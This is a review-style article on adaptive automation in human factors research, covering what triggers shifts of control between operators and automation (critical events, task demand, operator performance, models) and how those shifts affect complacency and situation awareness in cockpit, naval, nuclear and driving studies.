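# Adaptive Automation: What Triggers a Shift of Control and How It Affects Operator Awareness

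## What adaptive automation is and the problem it was meant to solve

In adaptive automation, the system itself reassigns tasks between the machine and the person during operation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have examined it mostly in aviation. Many have used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a desktop simulation of cockpit work.

A person at a monitor does several jobs at once. In one window, they use a joystick to hold a drifting circle on its centre point. In another, they watch four meters that show temperatures and pressures, and press a key whenever a pointer strays out of range. In a third, they pump fuel from supply tanks to keep two main tanks at a set level, and now and then a pump cuts out for a minute. Suppose a pump has just failed and the circle is sliding away from the centre. An adaptive system detects that the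 person is overloaded and takes over the meters without being asked. Some minutes later, when the fuel is under control, it hands the meters back, again without being asked.

Adaptive automation differs from static and adaptable automation. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) call automation static when its division of tasks is fixed in advance and does not respond to the operator or the situation. Their example is an ordinary autopilot, which a pilot can switch on or off but which does the same share of the work whether the pilot is overloaded or bored. In adaptable automation, the machine's share can vary, but only the operator can change it. This keeps the operator in charge but adds a task, which Vogl and colleagues point out can intrude on a pilot who is already overloaded. Adaptive automation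 removes that task because the system makes the change itself in response to a trigger, which can be an event, a measurement or a prediction.

A shift of control can move only part of a task. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divide a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and define ten levels by how the person and the computer share these functions. At the third level, "batch processing", the person decides what to do and the computer does it. At the ninth, "supervisory control", the computer generates, selects and acts, and the person only shares the monitoring. An adaptive system could move the meters in the example between these two levels without ever taking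 them away from the person completely.

### How operators lose track of an automated task

The case for adaptive automation rests on how static automation affects situation awareness. According to IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness*, the most widely adopted definition of the term is Mica Endsley's, which has three levels. The first is perceiving what is happening, such as one fuel tank reading low and one pump showing no flow. The second is understanding what it means, in this case that the pump has failed and the tank is draining faster than it fills. The third is projecting what comes next, such as the tank dropping below its target before the pump restarts. Each level depends on the ones below it.

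Researchers often measure awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which they freeze a simulation and ask the operator about its current and future state. Kaber and Endsley, for example, had thirty students clear moving targets from a display, stopped the simulation three times per trial at random moments, and asked them questions about all three levels of awareness. These questions interrupt the work. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) is part of a line of research on estimating awareness while the task continues. Many older experiments on automation did not measure awareness. They recorded how fast or how often people detected a fault, so readers have to infer awareness from those results.

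Operators who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it tend to intervene slowly or badly when the automation fails, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley illustrate it with a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradual loss of engine power that the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In the laboratory, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies an expert's rules) and then let it fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, most likely, they thought, because people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

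A related difficulty is mode confusion, a wrong belief about what the automation is currently doing or who controls a task. This may have happened before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The consultancy SA Technologies lists as a possible cause that the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

When adaptive automation was first proposed, the evidence that automation makes operators less aware was weaker than commonly believed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed the few existing experiments in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy drafted in 1990. Wickens and Kessel had found in 1981 that people who only monitored a tracking task were slower to detect a change in its dynamics than people who were steering. But in a 1987 study by Fuld, Liu and Wickens, which used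 a queue-sorting task, people caught wrong assignments better when they believed a computer was making them. That result is flawed, as Parasuraman and colleagues noted, because the "computer" was a replay of each person's own earlier session, so they were seeing the hard cases for a second time. In 1989, Kibbe and Wilson ran three experiments with an electronic warfare display and found no difference between what people remembered after manual work and after automated work. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the deficit might be confined to continuous tracking.

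### An experiment with missed faults

A second Navy report from the same year, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), provided much stronger evidence of the problem. Its 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, performed the three tasks described at the start. They always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while the computer monitored the meters. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press the right key. The experimenters told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

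The experiment had twelve ten-minute blocks, with sixteen faults in each. For half the participants, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, 14 of the 16 (87.5%) for some and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for others. For the other half, the share alternated between those two figures from one block to the next. In the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the automation off to imitate a complete failure.

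The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven blocks, people whose automation varied detected significantly more of the faults the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The constant group improved after the automation shut down, but not to the level of the others.

The varying group was better at catching faults because its automation's behaviour changed. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindsets, reasoning that someone who uses a device that always behaves the same way settles early on a view of it and stops checking. They called this complacency. The varying group did not gain accuracy by responding more slowly or by neglecting the tracking or the fuel to watch the meters. Practice at catching faults does not explain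 the result either. Within the constant group, people with the poor automation had seven faults to catch per block and people with the good automation had two, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly. The varying group averaged four and a half and outperformed both.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the finding in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a journal article that also narrowed it. They ran two experiments with forty participants and found that when watching the meters was the only task, people detected faults the automation had missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The lapse therefore appears when other work competes for attention, as it does in most real cockpits. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects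 experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

The 1992 experiment shows the problem clearly and suggests that some kind of variation keeps people looking, but it did not test adaptive automation. The reliability changed on a fixed schedule, without taking the operator into account, and the computer kept handling the meters until the shutdown at the end. The experiment measured fault detection and did not directly test what people understood. Making cockpit automation worse every other ten minutes would not be a practical way to keep a pilot alert. Adaptive automation would provide more useful variation by changing who does the task.

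### Where the idea came from

In the years after the Second World War, designers divided work between people and machines once, during design. Their best-known guide was Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people do better and what machines do better. In his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Raja Parasuraman traces the alternative to this fixed division back to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The idea took its recognisable form in William Rouse's *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer* (1976). Rouse was then working on pilots under a NASA grant, and a progress report from the same year, *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976), has a chapter on approaches to adaptive computer aiding. Rouse later recalled that pilots'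 comments on the idea in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", although by 1987 he found them positive, if still conservative.

In 1988, Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell added a model of the workload that an adaptive system should respond to. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks demand. In the model, it depends on how far the person feels from the goal, how much time is left, and how much effort it would take to reach the goal in that time. Workload can therefore rise as time runs out, even if the task stays the same. An adaptive system built on the model would first estimate how far workload is above or below its optimum, then identify which mental resource is under strain. It could respond by reassigning part of the task, restructuring it or redefining it.

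By the time of the Navy design report, these ideas had led to a proposal that a pilot would perform a function by hand while workload was moderate and pass it to the machine when workload peaked. This was meant to keep workload in a middle range and keep the pilot involved in the task and skilled at it. The report also argues that static automation suited to the average pilot wastes the abilities of a better one, who could have carried on unaided. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that all this was still conjecture. They wrote that design guidance rested mostly on "armchair" analysis, and that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

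Parasuraman and colleagues described four families of trigger. The simplest is a critical event, such as the detection of an enemy missile, which starts the automation however busy the pilot is. The second is workload, which the system can estimate from the operator's performance. The third uses signals from the body, such as brain activity, heart rate and pupil size. The fourth uses a model, rather than measurements taken at the time, to predict when the operator will be overloaded or what the operator intends to do. They thought hybrids of these might work best.

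### Taking a task and giving it back

A trigger can cause either invocation, which switches automation on for a task, or revocation, which switches it off and returns the task to the operator. Vogl and colleagues give the usual reasons: the system adds automation when the pilot's workload is too high and withdraws some when workload is low, to keep the pilot engaged. Operators with too little to do become less attentive and less aware, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* treats such periods as potentially just as disastrous as overload.

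The two directions affect awareness differently. Invocation frees attention for the remaining work but makes the operator less aware of the automated task. Both effects appeared in another experiment from the 1992 Navy report on performance. Eighteen young adults worked through a repeated sequence of ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten minutes by hand again, while a comparison group of six never had automation. People tracked better while the computer ran either the meters or the fuel, though the gains from automation generally shrank with practice. The experimenters had also planted small irregularities in the automated task for people to note and report afterwards. Participants reported half of them when the computer was tracking, 40% when it ran the meters and only 25% when it ran the fuel.

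Returning a task to the operator renews their contact with it, since they have to read the instruments in order to act on them. It also adds work, and the operator's understanding of the task may be out of date. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when participants took a task back. This is encouraging, but the changes followed a regular schedule and participants had been away from the task for only ten minutes.

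For this reason, a single awareness score for the whole job can mislead. When the system has just taken over the meters, the operator may know more about the fuel and less about the temperatures, and these changes may cancel out in the total. Timing is also a problem if workload is the trigger, because the system takes a task away at the busiest moment and returns it when the rush is over. The operator then resumes the task having missed the period when the most was happening.

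The idea gained some support from experiments in the two decades after the Navy reports. In the 2013 history, Parasuraman credits adaptive automation with reducing, "at least partly", unbalanced workload, complacency and loss of awareness, but he lists as unresolved whether the system or the user should control the adaptation. In the earlier report on missed faults, Parasuraman and colleagues had warned that adaptive systems might increase the amount of monitoring an operator has to do, because control shifts so often between operator and system. The operator must notice each shift, and may be looking elsewhere when the system starts one. The evidence therefore needs to show whether system-initiated shifts restore the operator's engagement with the work or add a new source of confusion about who is doing it.

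## Triggers tied to events and task demand

To use a critical event as a trigger, a designer or mission planner writes a rule in advance. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the general form, in which the system hands function F to the automation if it detects critical event E while a human is performing F. In the cockpit simulation described earlier, such a rule might hand the four meters to the computer whenever a fuel pump fails. The handover would happen the same way every time, whether the person was overwhelmed or had nothing else to do. A second rule has to set when the person gets the meters back, for example when the pump restarts.

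Parasuraman and colleagues consider the method they call critical-event logic adaptive because the automation stays off unless a particular event happens. Their example is a "pop-up" weapon delivery by a fighter aircraft. When the attack sequence starts, all of the aircraft's defensive measures switch to automatic so that the pilot can attend to the attack.

A change of control can follow an event without being adaptive. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up an automatic landing, but strong winds force the air traffic controller to send them to the opposite end of the runway, which has no equipment for automatic landings. They disengage the autopilot and fly by hand over mountains with little time. Control moves to the pilots when they least want more work, simply because the autopilot cannot do the job. An adaptive system needs a criterion for moving a task, such as better performance,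 greater safety or a more manageable workload.

### Three forms of the rule, and the Aegis modes

Event rules differ in how much they leave to the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues summarise three forms that Barnes and Grossman distinguished in a 1985 study of electronic warfare systems. Under emergency logic, the system carries out the whole response without the pilot, for instance when it detects a surface-to-air missile within a critical distance. Under executive logic, the system performs every step leading up to the final decision, which the pilot makes. Under automated display logic, the system takes over display work that is not critical to the coming event, freeing the pilot for the most important tasks.

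Inagaki rates the third form as highly automated as emergency logic, even though the pilot keeps the important tasks, because the computer decides which tasks are important, usually without involving the operator. Airliners already filter information in a comparable way. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until some 25 seconds after it passes V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer abort. This protects the crew from distraction, but until the bell rings they lack information that the aircraft's sensors have already recorded.

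Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, used event rules in operational service. As Parasuraman and colleagues describe it, the ship's commander sets a "doctrine", a small set of rules for how the system will behave in combat in the current environment. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares a missile when a critical event occurs, such as an enemy aircraft coming within a specified range, but the operator presses the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system operates the ship's defences without the operator, because a person could not respond in time. The last two modes correspond closely to Barnes and Grossman's executive and emergency forms.

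The Aegis doctrine moves much of the decision-making to before the battle, when the commander has time to think. Its designers kept the rules few so that the planner could understand their consequences. This also helps awareness, because an operator can anticipate a handful of rules. Parasuraman and colleagues still worried that the rules might interact in unforeseen ways in a complex environment.

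### Task demand as the trigger

A system can also treat the amount of work as an event. In air traffic control, it can add automation when the number of aircraft in a controller's sector passes a threshold. This number doesn't measure how well the controller is coping, so two controllers with the same traffic get the same help even if only one is struggling.

Air traffic control researchers have compared shifts of this kind with two fixed schedules, one always manual and one always automated. They measured pupil diameter, which increases with mental effort. Under heavy traffic, pupils were about equally wide on both fixed schedules, so permanent automation brought no visible relief when controllers needed it most. However, the pupils may already have been as wide as they could get, which would have hidden any difference. The physiological data suggested that shifting tasks during the work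 could limit mental workload, but the researchers cautioned that designers might have to give up some of this relief to keep controllers involved in the task.

In their review of triggers for nuclear control rooms, *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014) describe two further experiments that used predicted workload instead of a count. In the first, people performed best when automation increased with predicted workload. They did worse with no automation, and also with "clumsy" automation, which increased when there was little to do. This comparison separates the effect of when automation increases from the effect of having automation at all.

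In the second experiment, situation awareness was highest when people worked by hand throughout, lower under an adaptive scheme that was mostly manual, and lowest in the conditions that relied mainly on supervisory control. Awareness also dropped immediately after a shift. These results favour mostly manual adaptive automation over the mostly automated version, but they do not support the idea that shifting tasks makes people more aware than working by hand throughout. The immediate drop also suggests that a shift itself reduces awareness, even when it is timed using a sensible forecast of demand. A later recovery could outweigh the drop if the system shifted tasks seldom enough.

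### Emergencies that leave no time to ask

Designers of early adaptive systems generally wanted the machine to act only with the operator's consent, except in emergencies. In the Pilot's Associate, a US military programme to build a cockpit assistant, the system was to act without consent only when failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, defended this exception in detail in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995). Inagaki used probability theory to compare ways of dividing responsibility between human and machine, allowing for operators who distrust a warning or misread the situation, and showed that insisting on human control in every case is unwise.

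A later analysis concerns an engine failure during takeoff. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below V1 and continue if it has reached V1. This is hard to follow because the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles if stopping is right. Other events, such as a burst tire or a bird strike, can produce similar symptoms, and the alert may be false. Inagaki's model includes false alerts, wrong interpretations and hesitation, and assigns a loss to each wrong or late decision. It then compares the expected loss when the human decides with the expected loss when the computer does.

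When an engine seems to fail during takeoff, the authority to decide whether to abort should shift from the pilot to the computer as the time left to decide shrinks. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate because they cannot tell whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

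A better display can help the pilot decide, but it does not fully replace this transfer of authority, because the pilot has almost no time to use the information. An "Engine failure" message leaves the pilot to work out the right response, which is to stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki's model showed that if the pilot is to keep authority throughout, the display should give the answer directly, as "Go" or "Abort". But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999, decisions made with the improved display alone were less accurate than those made when authority moved between human and computer.

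Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, extend the argument to driving. A car ahead brakes sharply and the driver behind does not react. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Let *d* be the probability that it recognises a real hazard, *n* the probability that it correctly registers that the driver has not braked, and *r* the probability that a warned driver then responds effectively. If the two kinds of detection error are independent, the chances of preventing an accident are:

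- with a warning: *d* × *n* × *r*
- with automatic braking: *d* × *n*

Since *r* cannot exceed one, a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking. If *d* is 0.95, *n* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.8, a warning prevents about 75% of the accidents and automatic braking about 94%. The calculation assumes that the brakes work once the computer applies them.

By the same reasoning, wrongly detecting a hazard on a clear road does more harm when the computer brakes than when it only warns. The error is equally frequent in both cases, but after a needless emergency stop another car may hit the driver from behind. Designers could reduce such errors by letting the computer gather information for longer before it acts, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this delay hurts warnings in particular, since it uses up the time in which the driver would have responded. The case for machine action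 is therefore strongest where detection is reliable and little time remains. Their rule also checks that the driver has not already braked, so it takes some account of the person as well as the event.

There is less evidence from control rooms, but it supports the same conclusion. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear reactor, using a computer model of the operator. They compared three arrangements, in which the automation waited for approval, allowed a limited time for a veto, or acted and then informed the operator. The procedure was fastest on average with the veto, but the modelled operator's mental workload was lowest when the automation acted before informing the operator.

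Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) tested people's ability to respond to time-critical faults. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report that event-triggered automation improved performance during severe accidents, and on this basis they recommend it for time-critical situations. They suggest using it alongside other triggers and acknowledge that there is little research on it. Better performance does not establish that operators understood what was happening while the automation acted.

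*Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), by the same three researchers, partly addresses that question by examining operators' trust. When the automation took safety actions without allowing the person to intervene, trust held steady if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly reliable but made occasional errors. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right. A correct intervention can look like a malfunction to an operator with an outdated picture of the situation. Itoh and colleagues therefore concluded that situation awareness is important in making such systems acceptable, so operators still need to be kept informed even when the automation makes the decision.

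When a system must act at once, alerting the operator at the same moment can help them understand what it is doing. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, compared designs for a car that has detected sudden braking ahead. One design brakes and alerts the driver simultaneously, while another brakes just as quickly but alerts the driver some seconds later. The researchers excluded the second design from further study because the delayed alert does not make the car brake any sooner and leaves the driver unsure why it is slowing.

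### Takeover requests in automated driving

In conditionally automated driving, an event can return control to the driver. The car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself under set conditions, and the driver may stop watching the road but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. This request may follow a sensor fault or come as the car nears the end of the stretch of road where the system can operate. It begins the revocation of automation, at a time when the driver may not have looked at the traffic for several minutes.

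UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, calls the car's request for the driver to take over a "transition demand". The car must keep driving while the driver responds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally by slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre, unless a severe failure requires it sooner. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available to take over, which a rule based only on events would not require.

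How quickly a driver takes the wheel is easy to measure but indicates little about how well they understand the traffic. McDaniel's 1988 analysis of fighter cockpits, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, divides the delay into parts. A pilot watching the automation can intervene in about one second. A pilot busy with something else needs several seconds to detect that something has failed, find out what, refresh their awareness of the situation and decide what to do. A driver can shorten the measured delay by skipping some of these steps. Braking requires little more than seeing a car ahead, whereas changing lanes safely requires judging how fast other cars are approaching and where they will be in a few seconds.

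Inagaki and colleagues studied a simpler handover in a driving simulator. Twenty students used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front but cannot brake hard enough when that car stops suddenly. Each participant drove seventeen trials of about three minutes. In the first three, they had to notice for themselves when to take over. In the next seven, they received an alert to brake immediately when the car ahead slowed sharply. In the eleventh, the car ahead slowed sharply but no alert came.

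| Trial | Alert | Mean time to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not available | 1.62 s |
| 10 | Given correctly | 1.29 s |
| 11 | Missed | 2.63 s |

Participants responded a third of a second faster when an alert came, and a full second slower when one failed to come, than they did with no alert system. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the trials with alerts always followed the trials without them, but it cannot explain the loss. These participants were supposed to be supervising the car, so they had more reason to watch the road than drivers who are allowed to look away.

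Participants' comments during and between trials show more directly how they judged the traffic. Before the missed alert, 15 of 27 comments showed them relying on the alerts to assess the situation. Afterwards only 6 of 28 did, and in 20 of 28 they described assessing the situation themselves and using the alert as confirmation. For half the participants, the next alert failed too, and their average time to brake fell from 3.25 seconds at the first miss to 1.73 seconds at the second. The effect probably did not last, since ratings of trust in the alerts recovered quickly. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that designers should not expect a driver to stay vigilant after one bad experience.

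False alarms do damage too. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that they reduced drivers' trust and made drivers slower to brake. Drivers can learn to doubt a request that often arrives without cause, just as they can learn to wait for one that arrives reliably.

### Predictability and its limits

Event rules are the easiest triggers to build. The system only needs a way to detect the event, not a theory of how people think or a sensor on the operator's head. They are also the easiest to learn, because the same event always has the same effect. In military use, planners can match the rules to existing tactics. Event rules also help awareness, because operators who know the rule and see the event can work out whether they or the automation now has the task.

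However, the operator has to see the same event that the system detected. Inagaki considers a driver using adaptive cruise control when another car cuts in ahead. The driver may assume that the system has noticed the new car and will slow down, while the system is still keeping its distance from the original one. The driver knows the rule but is wrong about whether its condition has been met. Inagaki's remedy is a display that shows which car the system is following, so the driver can check.

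Critical-event logic also ignores the operator's state. It assumes that the event will overload the operator, but people facing the same event can differ greatly in how loaded they feel. The automation may take over a task that an experienced pilot could have managed easily. It will not help a pilot who is overloaded by a combination of small problems that no rule covers.

Designers also have to anticipate the events that should trigger a shift of control. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a terrain warning by applying full thrust to climb, but they did not retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. The aircraft had no mechanism to retract the brake automatically at full thrust. Inagaki argues that such a mechanism could have prevented the accident, since pilots would hardly ever want full thrust and the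 speed brake at the same time.

Adding more rules would cover more events but make the system less predictable, and predictability is the main reason to choose event rules. Parasuraman and colleagues regarded critical-event logic as a "baseline" for adaptive systems. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues take up the idea of a hybrid trigger in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* with their dynamic model of operator overload. In a hybrid trigger, the event can mark a moment when the operator may need help, and evidence about the operator can determine whether the system should provide it.

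## Triggers based on the operator's performance

A performance-based trigger relies on the fact that operators who need help often make mistakes. The system scores the operator's responses on a task for which it has the correct answers, for example by calculating the share of faults caught in the last ten minutes. If the score falls short of a criterion that the designer chose in advance, the system shifts a task.

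In the cockpit simulation, the system could count how many stray meter pointers the person notices. If they catch fewer than half, it could take over the fuel pumps to give them more time for the meters. It is practical to score one task and shift another because, if the system took over the meters completely, the person would stop responding to them and the system would lose the score it needs to decide when to hand them back.

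A model-based trigger shifts a task when a typical operator is likely to need the shift, without measuring the actual operator. If people generally stop checking an automated display after half an hour, the system can hand the display back to everyone at that point, including those who are still checking it carefully. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, point out that such a trigger ignores differences between operators and changes in the same operator from one moment to the next. A performance-based trigger can respond to both.

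A performance-based trigger can also respond to problems that start with the operator instead of the task. Tjerk de Greef and Henryk Arciszewski point out in *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* that fatigue and long periods in extreme conditions reduce an operator's capacity. For example, fatigue may lower an air traffic controller's score even if the number of aircraft stays the same.

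Operator fatigue may also be a reason to let the system start the shift. Morrison (1993) collected seven papers on adaptive automation for the US Navy in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. In one of them, Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that fatigued participants whose performance was deteriorating used optional automation less often.

### Handing a task back to people who have stopped checking it

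In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested both triggers as remedies for complacency. In three 30-minute sessions, participants performed the same three tasks as in the 1992 experiment on missed faults, again acting as backup to a computer that monitored the engine.

After 40 minutes, in the middle of the second session, the system gave everyone in the model-based group manual control of the engine task for ten minutes, then automated it again. In the performance-based group, the system did this only for participants whose monitoring up to then had failed to meet a criterion. For the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

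All the groups caught few of the faults the computer missed in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more of them than the controls did, even though the computer was doing the task again.

Two papers in Morrison's collection, from the same research group, report an experiment of this design with eighteen non-pilots and a criterion of 57%. In the first 40 minutes, participants caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. In the first ten minutes after the computer took the task back, the adaptive groups caught about 60% and the control group about 30%. One of the papers gives the overall benefit as "about 62%", which could mean either the detection rate or the improvement. Both readings imply similar detection rates, since a 62% improvement on 35% is about 57%.

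In the group's earlier work, people caught over 75% of faults when they monitored the engine by hand and about 32% when they were backing up the computer. Ten minutes of manual work therefore recovered more than half of the drop in detection under automation, though the gain shrank over the following blocks. The benefit was not limited to novices. Experienced pilots caught about 70% of faults by hand and 55% under automation, and they also improved after a ten-minute return to manual control under the model-based trigger.

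The research group also handed the task back to operators twice, in the fifth and eighth ten-minute blocks, to see whether this would keep the gain from fading. Overall detection was significantly better after these returns than before them. The test used only the model-based trigger, so the result supports repeated manual practice but doesn't show that the system has to measure operators' performance first.

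*Connectionist* modelling, which represents behaviour with a network of simple linked units, may explain the recovery. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model that accounts for the basic complacency effect, the benefit of returning control from time to time, and the effect of varying the automation's reliability. If the model is right, the lapse and the recovery may have a common cause, and a separate theory of adaptive automation is unnecessary.

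### Whether it helped to measure the operator

The experiments from the 1990s support handing the engine task back to the operator, but they provide little support for measuring the operator's performance first. The model-based and performance-based groups improved by about the same amount, as one would expect if nearly everyone in the performance-based group failed the criterion and received the same ten minutes of manual work as the model-based group. Most of them probably failed it, since average detection was 35% and the criterion was 57%.

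The two triggers can lead to different results only for people who pass the criterion, because only the model-based system interrupts them. A proper comparison would need many such people, but an experiment with eighteen participants divided among three groups could not have included many.

Because the results were similar, the Navy papers suggest that designers may have to choose between the triggers on other grounds, such as perceived workload or pilots' preferences. A further experiment in Morrison's collection compared model-based returns with two kinds of performance-based return, one of which the participant could refuse. Early results again showed no clear advantage for any of the three.

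A model-based trigger is much easier to build than a performance-based one, since it may need only a clock. The main advantage of a performance-based trigger is that it avoids unnecessary shifts for operators who already monitor well. That matters if each shift does some harm, as suggested by the nuclear control research, where awareness dropped immediately after a shift.

This trigger is also harder to use outside the laboratory. The experimenters had planted the faults, so their software had a record of every fault that the automation "missed" and could check whether the participant had caught it. A real monitoring system has no record of the faults it misses, so it cannot lower the operator's score for missing them too. A designer would have to insert artificial faults into the display, which could be dangerous in a real cockpit, or score the operator on some other task.

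### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments have not reliably reproduced the recovery. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, tested sixty people on the original Multi-Attribute Task Battery and its successor, MATB-II. The team included Mustapha Mouloua, who had worked on the 1996 experiment. They also compared cathode-ray screens with flat ones to match the conditions of the earlier studies.

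Four groups used the same version of the battery on the same type of screen, and all four got the monitoring task back halfway through. A fifth group used the original battery on a cathode-ray screen and never got the task back. Returning the task to operators had no significant effect on their monitoring, although detection differed significantly between the two versions of the battery.

This casts doubt on the size of the 1996 effect but is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Only one of the four groups used the same battery and screen as the control group, and MATB-II had no control group of its own, so the fair comparison involves a small part of the sample. The experiment also cannot show whether a performance-based trigger is worthwhile, because participants in all four groups got the task back regardless of how well they had monitored it.

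*Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007) poses a larger problem for the original finding. Jones gave 27 undergraduates repeated five-minute periods of manual monitoring, separated by about twenty minutes of automation, and compared them with 27 others who had no manual periods. The automation caught 30%, 60% or 90% of faults. People detected more faults and responded faster while monitoring manually, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may have been too short, or the carry-over may be less dependable than the first experiments suggested.

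Data on where people look give some indirect support for returning a task to the operator. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues had participants do three tasks at once for 90 minutes, one of them automated, and varied the automation's reliability. Participants looked at the automated task less and less when the automation was perfect and always on, and more and more when it never worked. Planned periods of manual control greatly reduced both trends. Under constant automation, participants also looked at the task less as their trust in the automation increased. Manual periods therefore seem to keep attention steadier, though someone can look at a display without understanding it.

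### Taking work away from people who miss changes

In the 1996 experiment, the system gave operators more work when they scored poorly, whereas Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser used a poor score to take work away. Both responses can make sense, because someone who misses a fault may have stopped looking or may be too busy to look. The score alone does not distinguish the two cases, so the designer has to decide in advance which is more likely. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, overload was a reasonable assumption.

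Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 supervised a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. The drone flew over the terrain and picked up twenty possible targets, and the participant had six seconds to zoom in on each one and identify it. The ground vehicle stopped seven times and waited for the participant to send it on or choose another route. Radio messages came in throughout, and participants had to acknowledge their own call sign, ignore others, and answer questions about the situation.

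Participants also had to watch a map. Eight times during each mission, an icon on the map moved by two grid squares, and they had to press the space bar if they noticed. The system used this *change detection* task to keep a running score of one part of awareness, the perception of what is happening. The task was hard. In a preliminary experiment without automation, participants caught only 13% of the changes that occurred while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing, and 35% of the others.

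In the main experiment, every participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified all the targets themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through each mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at that point only if the participant had detected fewer than half of the four changes so far. A spoken and written message announced the switch. Participants still had to follow what the software found because they had to choose a safe path for a platoon at the end.

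The detection and question scores below come from the second half of the missions, after any shift. Participants rated their workload once, at the end.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were significantly better than manual work on all three measures. The adaptive condition was also significantly better than the static one for change detection and workload, but not for the awareness questions. Participants took an average of 1.27 seconds to acknowledge their call sign in the adaptive condition, compared with 1.48 in the static condition and 1.51 in the manual one.

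The article reports the gain in change detection from adaptive automation as 54% in its results and 34% in its discussion. The means in the table work out to a gain of about 35%, or fifteen percentage points.

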